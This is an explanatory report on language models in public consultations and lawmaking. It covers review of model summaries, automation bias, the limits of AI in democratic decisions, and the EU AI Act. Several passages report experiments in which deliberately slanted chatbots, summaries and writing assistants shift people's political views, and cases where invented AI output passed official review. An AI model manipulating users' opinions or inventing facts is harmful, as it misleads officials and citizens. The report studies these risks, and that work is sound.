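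The controls worked in this case, as a government spokesperson pointed out, but the researchers warned that bots are becoming more sophisticated and that bodies with fewer resources may be less able to detect them. They could not establish who was behind the campaign, but noted that tobacco companies had previously tried to swamp consultations with favourable responses. A town council would be much easier to overwhelm, since a thousand fake comments would match the number of real ones.

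Campaign responses, unlike fake ones, can come from real people with real opinions, so the Water Commission published how many responses came by each route. A council could do the same, and also publish how many responses it removed and broadly why. That would help residents notice if it had thrown out genuine objections along with the fakes. Publishing the exact detection method would be riskier, because it could help the next campaign evade detection.

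### Models in lawmaking

Parliaments have begun to use models on the text of laws as well as on public comments. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation*, describes several examples:

| Country | What the model does | Who works with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | In the Senate, groups similar amendments and flags possible attempts to delay a bill. In the Chamber of Deputies, summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards | Staff who compare amendments and people who research and draft laws |
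| Brazil | Analyses and classifies legislative material, with a chat tool for internal use | Staff of the Chamber of Deputies |
| New Zealand | Drafts notes that explain each clause of a bill, in a trial | The office that drafts the country's laws |
| Estonia | Nothing yet, though the prime minister has suggested that parliament use AI to check bills for errors | Nobody yet |

Stokel-Walker does not report who has to approve the output in any of these cases. Approval matters most where the output determines what people read. Suppose two amendments are identical except that one requires a council to consult disabled residents and the other only allows it to. If the model groups them as duplicates and staff read only one, a senator may never learn that there was a choice. An error in an explanatory note is easier to find, because anyone can compare the note with the clause it explains.

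The Estonian suggestion came after a member of the public used AI to build a tool for finding mistakes in draft laws, and the tool flagged a problem in legislation that let online casinos avoid tax. The problem cost the state about €2 million a month. The model behind such a tool may be as opaque as any other, but this matters less when the tool points to a specific clause in a public text, because a lawyer can read the clause and check whether the tool is right.

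## Can human review catch what the model gets wrong?

A summary of a thousand comments is much harder to check than a single clause of a draft law, and councils have three ways to check it. Officials can read the themes or the summary, they can check the themes assigned to a sample of comments, or the people who wrote the comments can judge whether the result represents them.

| Review | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
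|---|---|---|
| Officials read the themes or the summary | Vague or duplicate themes, and claims that contradict what the officials know | Plausible inventions, and points that are absent |
| Officials check a sample of assignments | Common misfilings, and roughly how often they occur | Misfilings that affect only a small group |
| Participants judge the result | A misreading or omission of their own comment | Wrong totals, and errors that affect people who don't reply |

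If the model never proposes "access for disabled drivers" as a theme, the finished list will still look sensible to an official who reads it. If the official checks comment 417 against that list, they may decide that parking is the closest match and mark it as correct. The wheelchair user who wrote the comment would see the problem at once, but she couldn't tell whether 212 is the right total for parking.

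The UK's transport department spends most of its limited reviewing time on the list of themes. Computer Weekly quotes its evaluators as putting the chance of finding all the main themes this way at close to 100%. That estimate is plausible for main themes but not for rare ones.

### What a clean sample can hide

Suppose officials check 300 assignments, drawn at random from a national consultation with 50,000 responses, and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is just under 1%. The officials can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. (A handy approximation for a clean sample of $n$ is $3/n$.)

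But 1% of 50,000 is 500 responses, and the errors may all affect the same people. Suppose 250 people, or 0.5%, wrote about access for disabled drivers, and the model misfiled every one of them. The chance that the sample contains none of their responses is

$$0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$$

So about 22% of the time, the officials would find no errors and correctly report an error rate below 1%, even though the model had missed a whole group's view. When the sample does include responses from that group, it usually has only one or two, so the errors look isolated.

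A sample of about 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Adding a targeted search to the random sample takes less work. For example, reviewers could read every response that mentions wheelchairs or that two models classify differently. They still need the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

It may also be feasible for people to check every response. The experts on the water review spent under two seconds per response on average. At the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds, one person could check all 50,000 responses in about 320 hours, or roughly nine working weeks. That is a lot of time for a routine consultation, but not for a major reform.

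This arithmetic assumes that officials notice every error in the outputs they review. If they notice 60% of errors and find none in a sample of 300, that shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.7%.

### Do reviewers notice the errors in front of them?

Governments relied on human review before they had language models. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people could not do what the policies expected, and that the policies created a false sense of security.

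Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and missing problems that the system didn't flag. In a consultation, a reviewer could accept a wrong theme or fail to notice that one is missing.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a consultation. The researchers recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 New York excerpts using a list of 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

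| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's themes that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the majority's labels as the correct answers | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The model's answers were the same in both columns, so its apparent accuracy rose only because reviewers had seen those answers. This could change the results of a consultation, as the last row shows. Unaided readers found one reason for getting vaccinated in four excerpts. Readers who saw the model's suggestions found it nearly five times as often, which tied it for second place among people's personal motives. Reviewers adopted the suggestions even when told they came from AI.

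Reviewers who saw suggestions were also no faster than those who worked unaided, but they felt more confident. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can draw attention to something a reader overlooked, but nobody can tell which ones from the reviewed labels. The participants were online workers, and officials who know the subject might resist the suggestions more.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers against a model's errors, at least in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the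 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An official who has seen the tool get the first few dozen comments right is in a similar position.

By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where some doctors received material prepared by a model. Their notes were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who received none, which suggests that they did not simply copy the model. But they may have made little use of the material, and the trial does not show whether they would have caught the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a council can't assume that its reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in radiology.

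### A slanted summary can change the reviewer's mind

A reviewer can check a summary's claims against the comments it summarizes, but needs an independent view to judge whether its emphasis is fair. Several experiments suggest that a slanted model can shift that view.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and then made a final decision. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to be liberal or conservative without telling the participants.

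Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. People who recognised the slant were no less affected, though those who said they knew more about AI were affected slightly less. In a second task, which asked for opinions about little-known policies, the slanted chatbots had a significant effect in five of eight comparisons with the neutral one.

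Officials are more likely to read a summary than to argue with a chatbot. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how AI summaries affect attitudes, using 2,004 people and mock search results on four debated health issues. Compared with no summary, summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for related policies moved clearly only when the summary stressed harms, although the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

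Writing with a model can have a similar effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people who wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the model's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An official who drafts a consultation report with such an assistant could be affected in the same way.

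In these experiments the researchers deliberately slanted the models or summaries, and none of the participants had the job of reviewing a summary for bias. The slant in ordinary summaries is probably weaker. But an official who reads the summary first may then read the comments with a view the summary has already shaped. Reading some of the comments first takes little time and avoids this.

### Invented facts that passed review

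**A football match that never took place.** In October 2025 a safety group convened by Birmingham City Council barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, relying mainly on information from West Midlands Police. The UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee found in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that some of the force's key claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam came from a query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

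The group decided on the ban on 16 October, after hearing from the police in person. When it reconsidered the decision on 24 October, it had a written police report that mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that Copilot had invented. The invented match cannot have caused the original decision, because it appeared only afterwards. But a police letter of 10 October had already included false claims, some from an AI search. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026) argues that these inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

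The report was approved at the most senior level of the force, then went to a safety group responsible for assessing the risk. But some of its material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the committee found that the safety group had not challenged the evidence enough. The chief constable twice told MPs that the match had not come from AI, then corrected this in writing.

Cooke concludes that the force suffered from confirmation bias about the fans. If so, the invented material got through partly because it fitted what officers already believed. People also introduced errors. The report said 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, a claim the chief constable later called a "professional assumption".

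In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy, which was already out for public comment. The news site News24 had found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references did not exist, and editors of the journals confirmed this, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated references without checking them.

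A small random check would probably have exposed the problem. With six false references among 67, looking up 20 at random would have given an 89% chance of finding at least one. This suggests that the errors were missed because of a lack of checking rather than because they were hard to find. The case is not unusual. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* lists similar errors in consultants' reports for the Australian and Newfoundland governments, and in two reports from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

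Journalists helped expose both cases by comparing the documents with independent sources. The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the Amsterdam claims, and News24 looked for the articles. Residents could check a consultation summary this way only if the council published the comments.

### What makes review work better?

A link can take the official from a claim in the summary, such as that residents worry about deliveries, straight to the comments behind it. This should help, because people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking is easy compared with doing the task alone. When checking isn't comparatively easy, explanations can increase overreliance.

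*DeTAILS* (2025) presents a tool that links a model's themes to the original text so that researchers can check them. In a trial, 18 researchers worked quickly, largely agreed with the themes and felt in control. These results suggest that the tool is usable, but they do not show that the researchers caught more errors, since Schroeder and colleagues' participants also felt more confident while adopting the model's suggestions. A better test would plant errors and compare how many of them people find with and without the links.

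Readers also cannot find omissions by following the links, because no link leads to a comment that the summary left out. The council could address this by listing the comments that the summary doesn't link to.

**Judging before seeing the output.** Researchers have more directly tested having reviewers form their own judgement first, though mostly outside consultations. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate from tissue images before seeing an AI system's. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for the system's wrong one. In 29 others, the system led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

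The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the system was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants first judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When the system's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

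A council can avoid this problem with a blind test like the transport department's, in which reviewers never see the model's answers. A second official would then look at the comments on which the reviewers and the model disagree. This takes longer per comment, so it suits a sample better than the whole consultation.

**Published error rates.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. An error rate from a blind test can provide them, but one from a test that wasn't blind may overstate the system's performance, as the 0.79 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment did. There is much less evidence on whether publishing an error rate makes officials more alert.

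The council should also test how well its reviewers catch errors, first when they start and again once they are used to the system. It could plant 20 misfiled comments among the genuine ones and count how many the officials find. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated use. In his research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, which later made people worse at spotting even obvious errors.

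Green goes further and proposes that agencies must show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The police inspectorate's recommendations after the Birmingham case, reported in Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), are more modest. They include quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence, and guidance that safety groups should declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the output. Reviewers can at least use a declaration to see which claims to look up.

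The council could send each resident the theme it assigned to their comment and the passage of the summary that covers it, and invite corrections. Residents know what they meant, so they are less likely than officials to accept a plausible misreading.

Suppose the model has misfiled five out of a thousand comments, all five about disabled access. Officials who check 50 comments at random have a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If each of the five residents has a 20% chance of replying, independently of the others, the council has a $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of hearing from at least one. If each has only a 5% chance, that falls to 23%, the same as the officials' sample. People who have little time or find official letters hard to read may be the least likely to reply, and a model may also be more likely to misread their comments.

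The Habermas Machine's critique round comes closest to testing this right, but participants corrected a short text written for about five people, and a model made the revisions. A council could run a better test by inviting corrections in one consultation, having an official decide on each, and publishing how many it received and accepted.

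## When does informing a political decision become making it?

Careful review makes a summary more accurate, but even an accurate summary can influence a decision more than anyone intended. Researchers often say that a model should only inform political decisions, as Boehmer and colleagues say of their slates. Whether it does only that depends partly on its task and partly on how the people in charge use its output.

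The table orders the main jobs by how much they formally leave to people.

| Job | What the model supplies | What people still decide | When the output settles the matter anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A comment in another language | Everything | The translation reverses the meaning, and no reader knows the original language |
| Summary | An account of what residents think | What to do about it | Councillors read nothing else |
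| Agenda | The questions or options to discuss | Which option to adopt | An option is missing and nobody adds it |
| Draft | The text of a policy or statement | Whether to accept or amend it | The deadline leaves no time for amendments |
| Recommendation | One option, with reasons | Whether to follow it | Councillors follow every recommendation |
| Binding decision | The result | Nothing, unless someone can appeal | Always |

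A council's actual control over a decision can differ from its formal role. A council that reads the comments and rejects a third of the recommendations has more control than one that always votes in line with a summary.

### How a summary can settle a vote

Nine councillors are about to vote on closing the high street to cars. Whatever residents think, three will support the closure and four will oppose it. The other two will support it unless it would cut off people who cannot walk far. Thirty of the thousand comments from residents describe this problem, but the model summarising them has filed them under parking with 182 other comments. Councillors read in the summary that 212 residents are worried about parking, and an official proposes 40 new spaces behind the station. That satisfies the two undecided councillors, and the closure passes by five votes to four. If the summary had included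 the problem described in the 30 comments, both would have voted against the closure, and it would have failed by six votes to three.

The councillors followed procedure when they debated and voted, and residents can vote them out. A summary is also supposed to influence the vote. The problem is that the same thousand comments could have led to either result, depending on how the model classified 30 of them. No councillor knew this, because none had read the comments. In that sense the model made the decision, although its task was near the harmless end of the table.

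If seven councillors had supported the closure from the start, the same mistake would have changed nothing. The same model doing the same job can therefore inform one decision and settle another, and a council can't always predict which votes will be close.

An official who misread the comments could have settled the vote the same way. Lazar and Manuali still argue for holding models to a higher standard. Officials answer for their mistakes, and the biases of many officials are likely to cancel out over time. A single model may summarise consultations for hundreds of councils, and if it tends to overlook disabled residents, it may do so in all of them.

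### What reason does the losing side have to accept the result?

Lazar and Manuali would keep models well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because some steps in a democratic process have value in themselves. Voting affirms that citizens are equals even though some hold far more power than others. It also authorises officials to act on everyone's behalf, and taking part in politics can be good for the people who do it. If a model could predict every resident's vote perfectly, a council could get the right total without a referendum, but no resident would have exercised any control.

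The rest of the argument is about people who disagree and have to go on living together. Suppose Dee opposes the closure and loses a show of hands. She may think the decision foolish, but she can count the hands, and she knows her side could win next time under the same rule. Now suppose a model reads everyone's opinions and writes a compromise, which the council adopts. Dee cannot find out why her view counted for so little, and nobody can assure her that the model was unbiased or that no one tampered with its input. Lazar and Manuali want such conflicts settled by procedures that are "fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable", and they doubt language models will ever meet that standard.

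Lazar and Manuali see more promise in using models in the informal debate that surrounds formal decisions. Models could moderate online discussions, rank social media posts in ways that discourage extremism, and explain government services to people who struggle with the national language. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that formal and informal politics have no sharp boundary between them. They also think that models could eventually help governments learn much more from public consultations, once researchers have worked out what a good summary is. Their limit on formal uses is therefore not absolute, and summarising is close to it. They warn that if people can easily challenge a summary's accuracy, the side it disfavours has a reason to dismiss it.

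The high street vote shows a gap in the argument from visible rules. Dee could see the hands go up, and so could the wheelchair users whose comments never reached the councillors. A visible vote gives the losers reason to accept the count, but not to trust the information the councillors had.

### Can people consent to a rule they cannot follow?

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, base their limit on consent. They argue that political legitimacy requires informed consent to the rules that transfer power. Everyone must be able to see the rules and must know that everyone else can see them too. "One person, one vote" meets this condition, but a model that reads people's opinions and produces a collective judgement does not, because it weights each opinion in ways that hardly anyone can interpret, and people cannot commit themselves to something they do not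 understand.

A defender of models could reply that voting is itself a crude measure of what people want, so a model that captures the nuances might do better. Revel and Pénigaud answer that there is no single collective will for the model to measure. They give an example with seven voters and three options, which fits the high street well:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
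|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Close the street | Close it at weekends | Leave it open |
| 2 | Close it at weekends | Leave it open | Close the street |
| 1 | Leave it open | Close it at weekends | Close the street |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the town closes the street, with four votes out of seven. Another common rule, the Borda count, gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice:

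$$\text{Close: } 4 \times 2 = 8 \qquad \text{Weekends: } 4 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 9 \qquad \text{Open: } 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$$

Now the town closes the street only at weekends. Both rules are reasonable and nobody has changed their mind. A model that reports what the town wants must choose between such results, and nobody can tell how it chooses. If the town publishes its voting rule, residents can at least argue about whether to use that rule.

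Revel and Pénigaud conclude that people should use a model's account of public opinion as a compass, to guide their decisions without dictating them. They propose a tool for this called an AI Reflector. A model would ask people open questions, prompt them to think about their answers, and then describe where they agree and where they can't. They expect it to be harder to interpret than the Habermas Machine or the slate procedure, since the model might not use predicted ratings at all. They accept this because no binding decision would follow from the result. They therefore object to opacity in binding decisions but are willing to tolerate quite a lot of it elsewhere.

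The consent condition may be too strict if taken literally. Few citizens could explain the Schulze method, or the formula that divides seats among parties in their own parliament, but most people do not regard elections that use them as illegitimate. A weaker condition seems more realistic: anyone who wants to follow how the rule works can do so, or can ask someone they trust to do it. Unlike the Schulze method, a language model still fails this condition, because someone who reruns the model learns what it produced but not what rule it applied.

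Revel and Pénigaud also point out that, unlike an official, a model cannot answer for its output. They add that politicians may feel bound by principles they have defended in public, even if they sometimes invent reasons after the fact.

### A stricter limit

Parent (2026), in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, rejects any direct involvement of generative AI in decision-making. He also objects to a model in "opaque dialogue with a decision body", so his limit applies well before the binding decision. A mayor who privately asks a chatbot what to do about the high street would breach this limit, even if she then thought it over and signed the order herself. Lazar and Manuali's argument about visible rules would not obviously rule this out, since the formal procedure would not change.

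One of Parent's reasons is that opaque systems serve as an "accountability sink". Leaders can introduce a bias that nobody can trace, and they can blame the system if the decision goes badly. Adding a human reviewer may make this worse, because Parent expects people to blame the reviewer for mistakes and rarely the person who installed the system. He also argues that checking a model's answer takes at least as much effort as doing the research oneself. That is too general, since an official can check an academic reference in a minute or two. But it is about right for a summary of a thousand comments, because the only sure way to find out what the summary omits is to read them all.

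Parent's other main reason would apply even if a model found the perfect compromise every time. He argues that people come to trust shared rules by helping to shape them, and that without this process they would have little sense of belonging to a political community. Lazar and Manuali make a similar point about participation, but Parent puts more emphasis on what a community learns from its own arguments and mistakes.

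He proposes a public map of the arguments about each decision, on which each idea would appear once, linked to the different ways people have put it and to the arguments for and against it. Models could help residents express their points clearly and flag possible contradictions for people to examine. The map would have to group differently worded comments under one idea, and Parent suggests that software could propose the groupings. Grouping of this kind hid the 30 comments about access, but on a public map a wheelchair user could at least see where her comment had gone and ask for a separate entry. Parent presents this as a research programme and acknowledges that attempts to unify knowledge in this way have remained marginal.

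### The case for a larger role

Supporters of augmented democracy think these limits defend a system that already represents people badly. They want software agents to extend people's participation in politics, an idea that *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* traces to Hidalgo (2018). In an election, citizens choose between bundles of policies. Ana may like one party's plans for transport and another's for schools, but she has only one vote. Under direct democracy she could express a view on each policy, but few people have time to study dozens of proposals. An agent that knew her opinions could do much of this work for her.

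Software agents can also reveal disagreements that parties hide. The thesis describes an experiment with Swiss parliamentary records in which each agent represented one lawmaker and agents from the same party deliberated together. Their statements covered a wider range of views within the party than its official communications did, although mainly for parties on the left and in the centre. This use informs voters without deciding anything for them, and journalists and the lawmakers can check the results because the records are public.

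Letting agents vote goes beyond informing a decision. Lazar and Manuali grant that politicians often represent their voters poorly, and they think experiments with agents are worth running. But the best model in the thesis predicted 77% of people's choices between two policies. At that rate, an agent that made 20 such choices for Ana would get four or five wrong. Better models would make fewer errors, but they would still take her existing opinions as given, which is Lazar and Manuali's objection. If Ana never hears Dee explain how the shops get their deliveries, she has no chance to change her mind.

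The thesis adds two risks. Citizens who trust their agents may stop trying to understand what they are voting for, which it calls political deskilling. Agents also need detailed data about citizens' political opinions, which a government that turned authoritarian could use to monitor or manipulate them. The thesis therefore recommends that citizens control how their agents work as well as approve the results. Although it is sympathetic to augmented democracy, it supports using agents only to inform decisions. In a modest version, the agent might sort the 20 policies by how uncertain its predictions of Ana's views are, so that she can spend her time on the most doubtful ones.

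Another argument for a larger role for AI is that good results also make a government legitimate. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) describes how AI could increase political legitimacy by identifying pressing problems, forecasting the effects of policies and evaluating whether they work. If a system found a street layout that halved accidents, residents would have a good reason to accept it even if they could not follow the calculation.

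Revel and Pénigaud agree that outcomes matter to some extent, but they reply that greater knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Experts have authority in a democracy because citizens grant it and can take it away. If people came to regard a system as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to contradict it, and in practice citizens could no longer take its authority away.

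This reply is convincing when people disagree about goals, but less so when they share one and can measure progress. The council could set a target for accidents, try the system's layout for a year, and restore the old one if accidents did not fall. Residents would then keep control without understanding the system. But nobody can measure in the same way whether the high street should serve shoppers or delivery drivers, and most of the thousand comments are about conflicts of that kind.

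Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, suggests a different way to give citizens control. The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. Abiri would have the public draft such principles through hearings and citizens' assemblies, and would require developers to use them in training all the most advanced models in a jurisdiction. Citizens could then debate the rules a model is supposed to follow. But Abiri acknowledges that clear principles do little to explain individual decisions. Under a principle such as "give proper weight to the needs of disabled people", a resident could complain about where the model filed her comment, but she still would not know why it was filed there.

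### Does openness lead people to accept the result?

If a council tells residents that it uses AI in a public deliberation, they may become less willing to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in February 2025, chosen to be representative of the German population. Each person read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to people. When AI did the task, respondents were less interested in taking part and expected a lower-quality discussion.

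The penalty was smaller among people who saw AI as beneficial to society and larger among those who saw it as risky. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that these attitudes could create a new divide in participation, distinct from the familiar ones of education and social background. This could also bias the results of a consultation, because if residents who distrust AI stay away, even a perfectly accurate summary will leave out their views on the high street. Hiding the use of the model would avoid the penalty only until someone found out.

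The penalty does not seem to apply equally to every use. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, asked 1,205 German citizens about decisions on where to build wind turbines, made either by politicians alone or by politicians with support from AI. Decisions by politicians alone scored slightly higher on input legitimacy, which concerns whether citizens' views count. The researchers detected no difference in how people judged the procedure or the result. Describing the energy supply as a matter of national security did not significantly change these judgments. In the earlier experiment by Starke and Lünich, the 572 participants also considered existing human decision-making in the European Union the most open to citizens.

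People may mind AI less when it advises politicians than when it stands between them and other participants. That would explain why the two recent studies differ, but it is a guess, because the studies also asked different questions about different topics. Support for politicians' use of AI is generally not high. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, found Germans sceptical overall, and Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions.

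A harder test of acceptance is whether people still trust a procedure after losing, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested this with 181 online workers in the US, who voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers then told all participants that the decision had gone against them, however they had voted.

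About half of the participants had spoken to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. Separately, the researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to see a display of other people's positions before the result. A model had predicted each position from that person's interview, with an average accuracy of 82%. Participants who saw the display could click on a person to read about their experiences and hear them in their own voice. The others saw only the proposal and the result.

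| What the researchers measured | Effect of the display, in standard deviations | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the group reached the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their own input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

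The display made people trust decisions that they still disagreed with, which is what losers' consent requires. But the effects in the table are for people who had not been interviewed. For those who had, the estimated effect on trust was only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. Residents who write to a council have also made some effort, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to how they would react.

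The experiment also illustrates that trust in a decision is weak evidence about how it was made. The researchers had fixed the results in advance and selected the people on display so that their average support matched those results. Some participants correctly suspected that the percentages were not real. The display still increased trust in decisions that no participant could have changed. A council could use the same technique to make residents feel better about a decision it had already made.

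None of these experiments tested whether people accept a result more readily when they can read the rules and prompts behind it. Fulay and colleagues come closest, but they showed participants the people behind a decision rather than how the model worked. The comparison group also had almost no information, so another kind of explanation might have worked equally well.

*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, which reports two survey experiments without AI, found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. One of Fulay's interviewees made the same connection: "When it went my way... they must have listened." This is a problem for the argument that good outcomes create legitimacy, at least if the evidence is that people approve of the outcomes, because they may be approving of having won.

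People on the losing side of a decision can accept the result without help from a model. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes a 2023 study of a citizens' assembly of about 100 people where this happened. Assemblies usually give participants time to hear each other out, and the recorded voices in Fulay's display may have worked partly because they offered a little of that experience.

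### How a council can check who is deciding

The arguments for a limit suggest four things to check before a council relies on a model's output. These checks matter most when a decision is contested or hard to reverse. They matter less when a model picks the colour of new benches, which the council can repaint.

**Can the deciders consult the original inputs?** Councillors in the example could have asked for the comments, but nobody did. The council could give each of them the summary and 20 comments drawn at random. With no overlaps, nine councillors would read 180 comments, and the chance that they would miss all 30 about access would be about 0.2%. Each councillor would have a 54% chance of seeing none of them, so they would need to discuss what they had read before voting.

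Even with access to the comments, the council's reviewers may not notice an error that looks as plausible as the invented football match did in Birmingham. The council can learn how much they miss by planting errors for them to find and by recording corrections from residents.

**Can officials depart from the output?** Formal permission means little if the summary arrives the night before the vote, or if officials have to justify every change in writing but can accept the output without comment. The council could require a short justification for accepting the output as well as for changing it, and record how often people change or reject it. A low rate may only mean that the output was good, but if reviewers also miss most of the errors planted to test them, they are probably not exercising much judgement.

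Requiring a council to give its own reasons responds to Revel and Pénigaud's point that a model cannot answer for what it writes, and to Parent's worry that leaders will hide behind it. A simple check is to delete every reference to the model's output from the council's published decision and see whether an argument remains. This would remove "Parking was the most common theme" but leave "Disabled drivers can use the new spaces behind the station", to which a wheelchair user could reply that the station is 600 metres from the pharmacy.

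## What limits do laws and official rules set?

The main laws on AI do not require a council to run any of these checks on a summary of public comments. Their strictest duties apply to courts, elections and decisions about individual people, so they do not cover a consultation about a street. Some disclosure duties do apply to it, but they have large exceptions.

### Why the EU's strictest rules miss a consultation

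The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk areas includes "administration of justice and democratic processes", which has only two entries. The first covers systems that help judges research facts and law and apply the law to a case. The second covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. This second entry excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for planning a campaign.

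A council that asks residents for comments is not holding a trial or a vote. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, so a use that is not on it is exempt from the duties attached to the list, even if it greatly affects democracy. The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* also exclude opinion research by sociological agencies from the election entry, provided that its only function is to inform people.

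The same examples show how much more protection a party to a court case would get than a resident who comments on a street:

| What the model does | For a court | For a council consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Sorts incoming texts by type | Exempt, as a narrow or preparatory task | Not on the list |
| Summarises or selects the key arguments | Could be high-risk | Not on the list |
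| Drafts the decision | High-risk | Not on the list |

The difference exists because a judgment binds particular people, who may lose their home or their liberty, while voters can remove councillors who decide badly. But voters can only react to what they know, and in the high street example nobody knew that the summary had hidden 30 comments about disabled access.

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory.

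The draft guidelines also prevent a provider from avoiding the high-risk label just by requiring a person to check the output or by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. The European Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision. These rules make sense for consultations too, since sorting comments can settle a vote even when people review the result. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law if they fall within a listed area and are risky enough. Democratic processes are already a listed area, so it could probably add some consultation tools.

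If the town held a referendum on the closure, the law would cover more systems. A chatbot built to persuade residents to vote yes would count as high-risk, but one that only told them where to vote would not. A digital twin that advised Ana how to vote would probably also be covered, because the Commission's examples include applications that match voters with parties.

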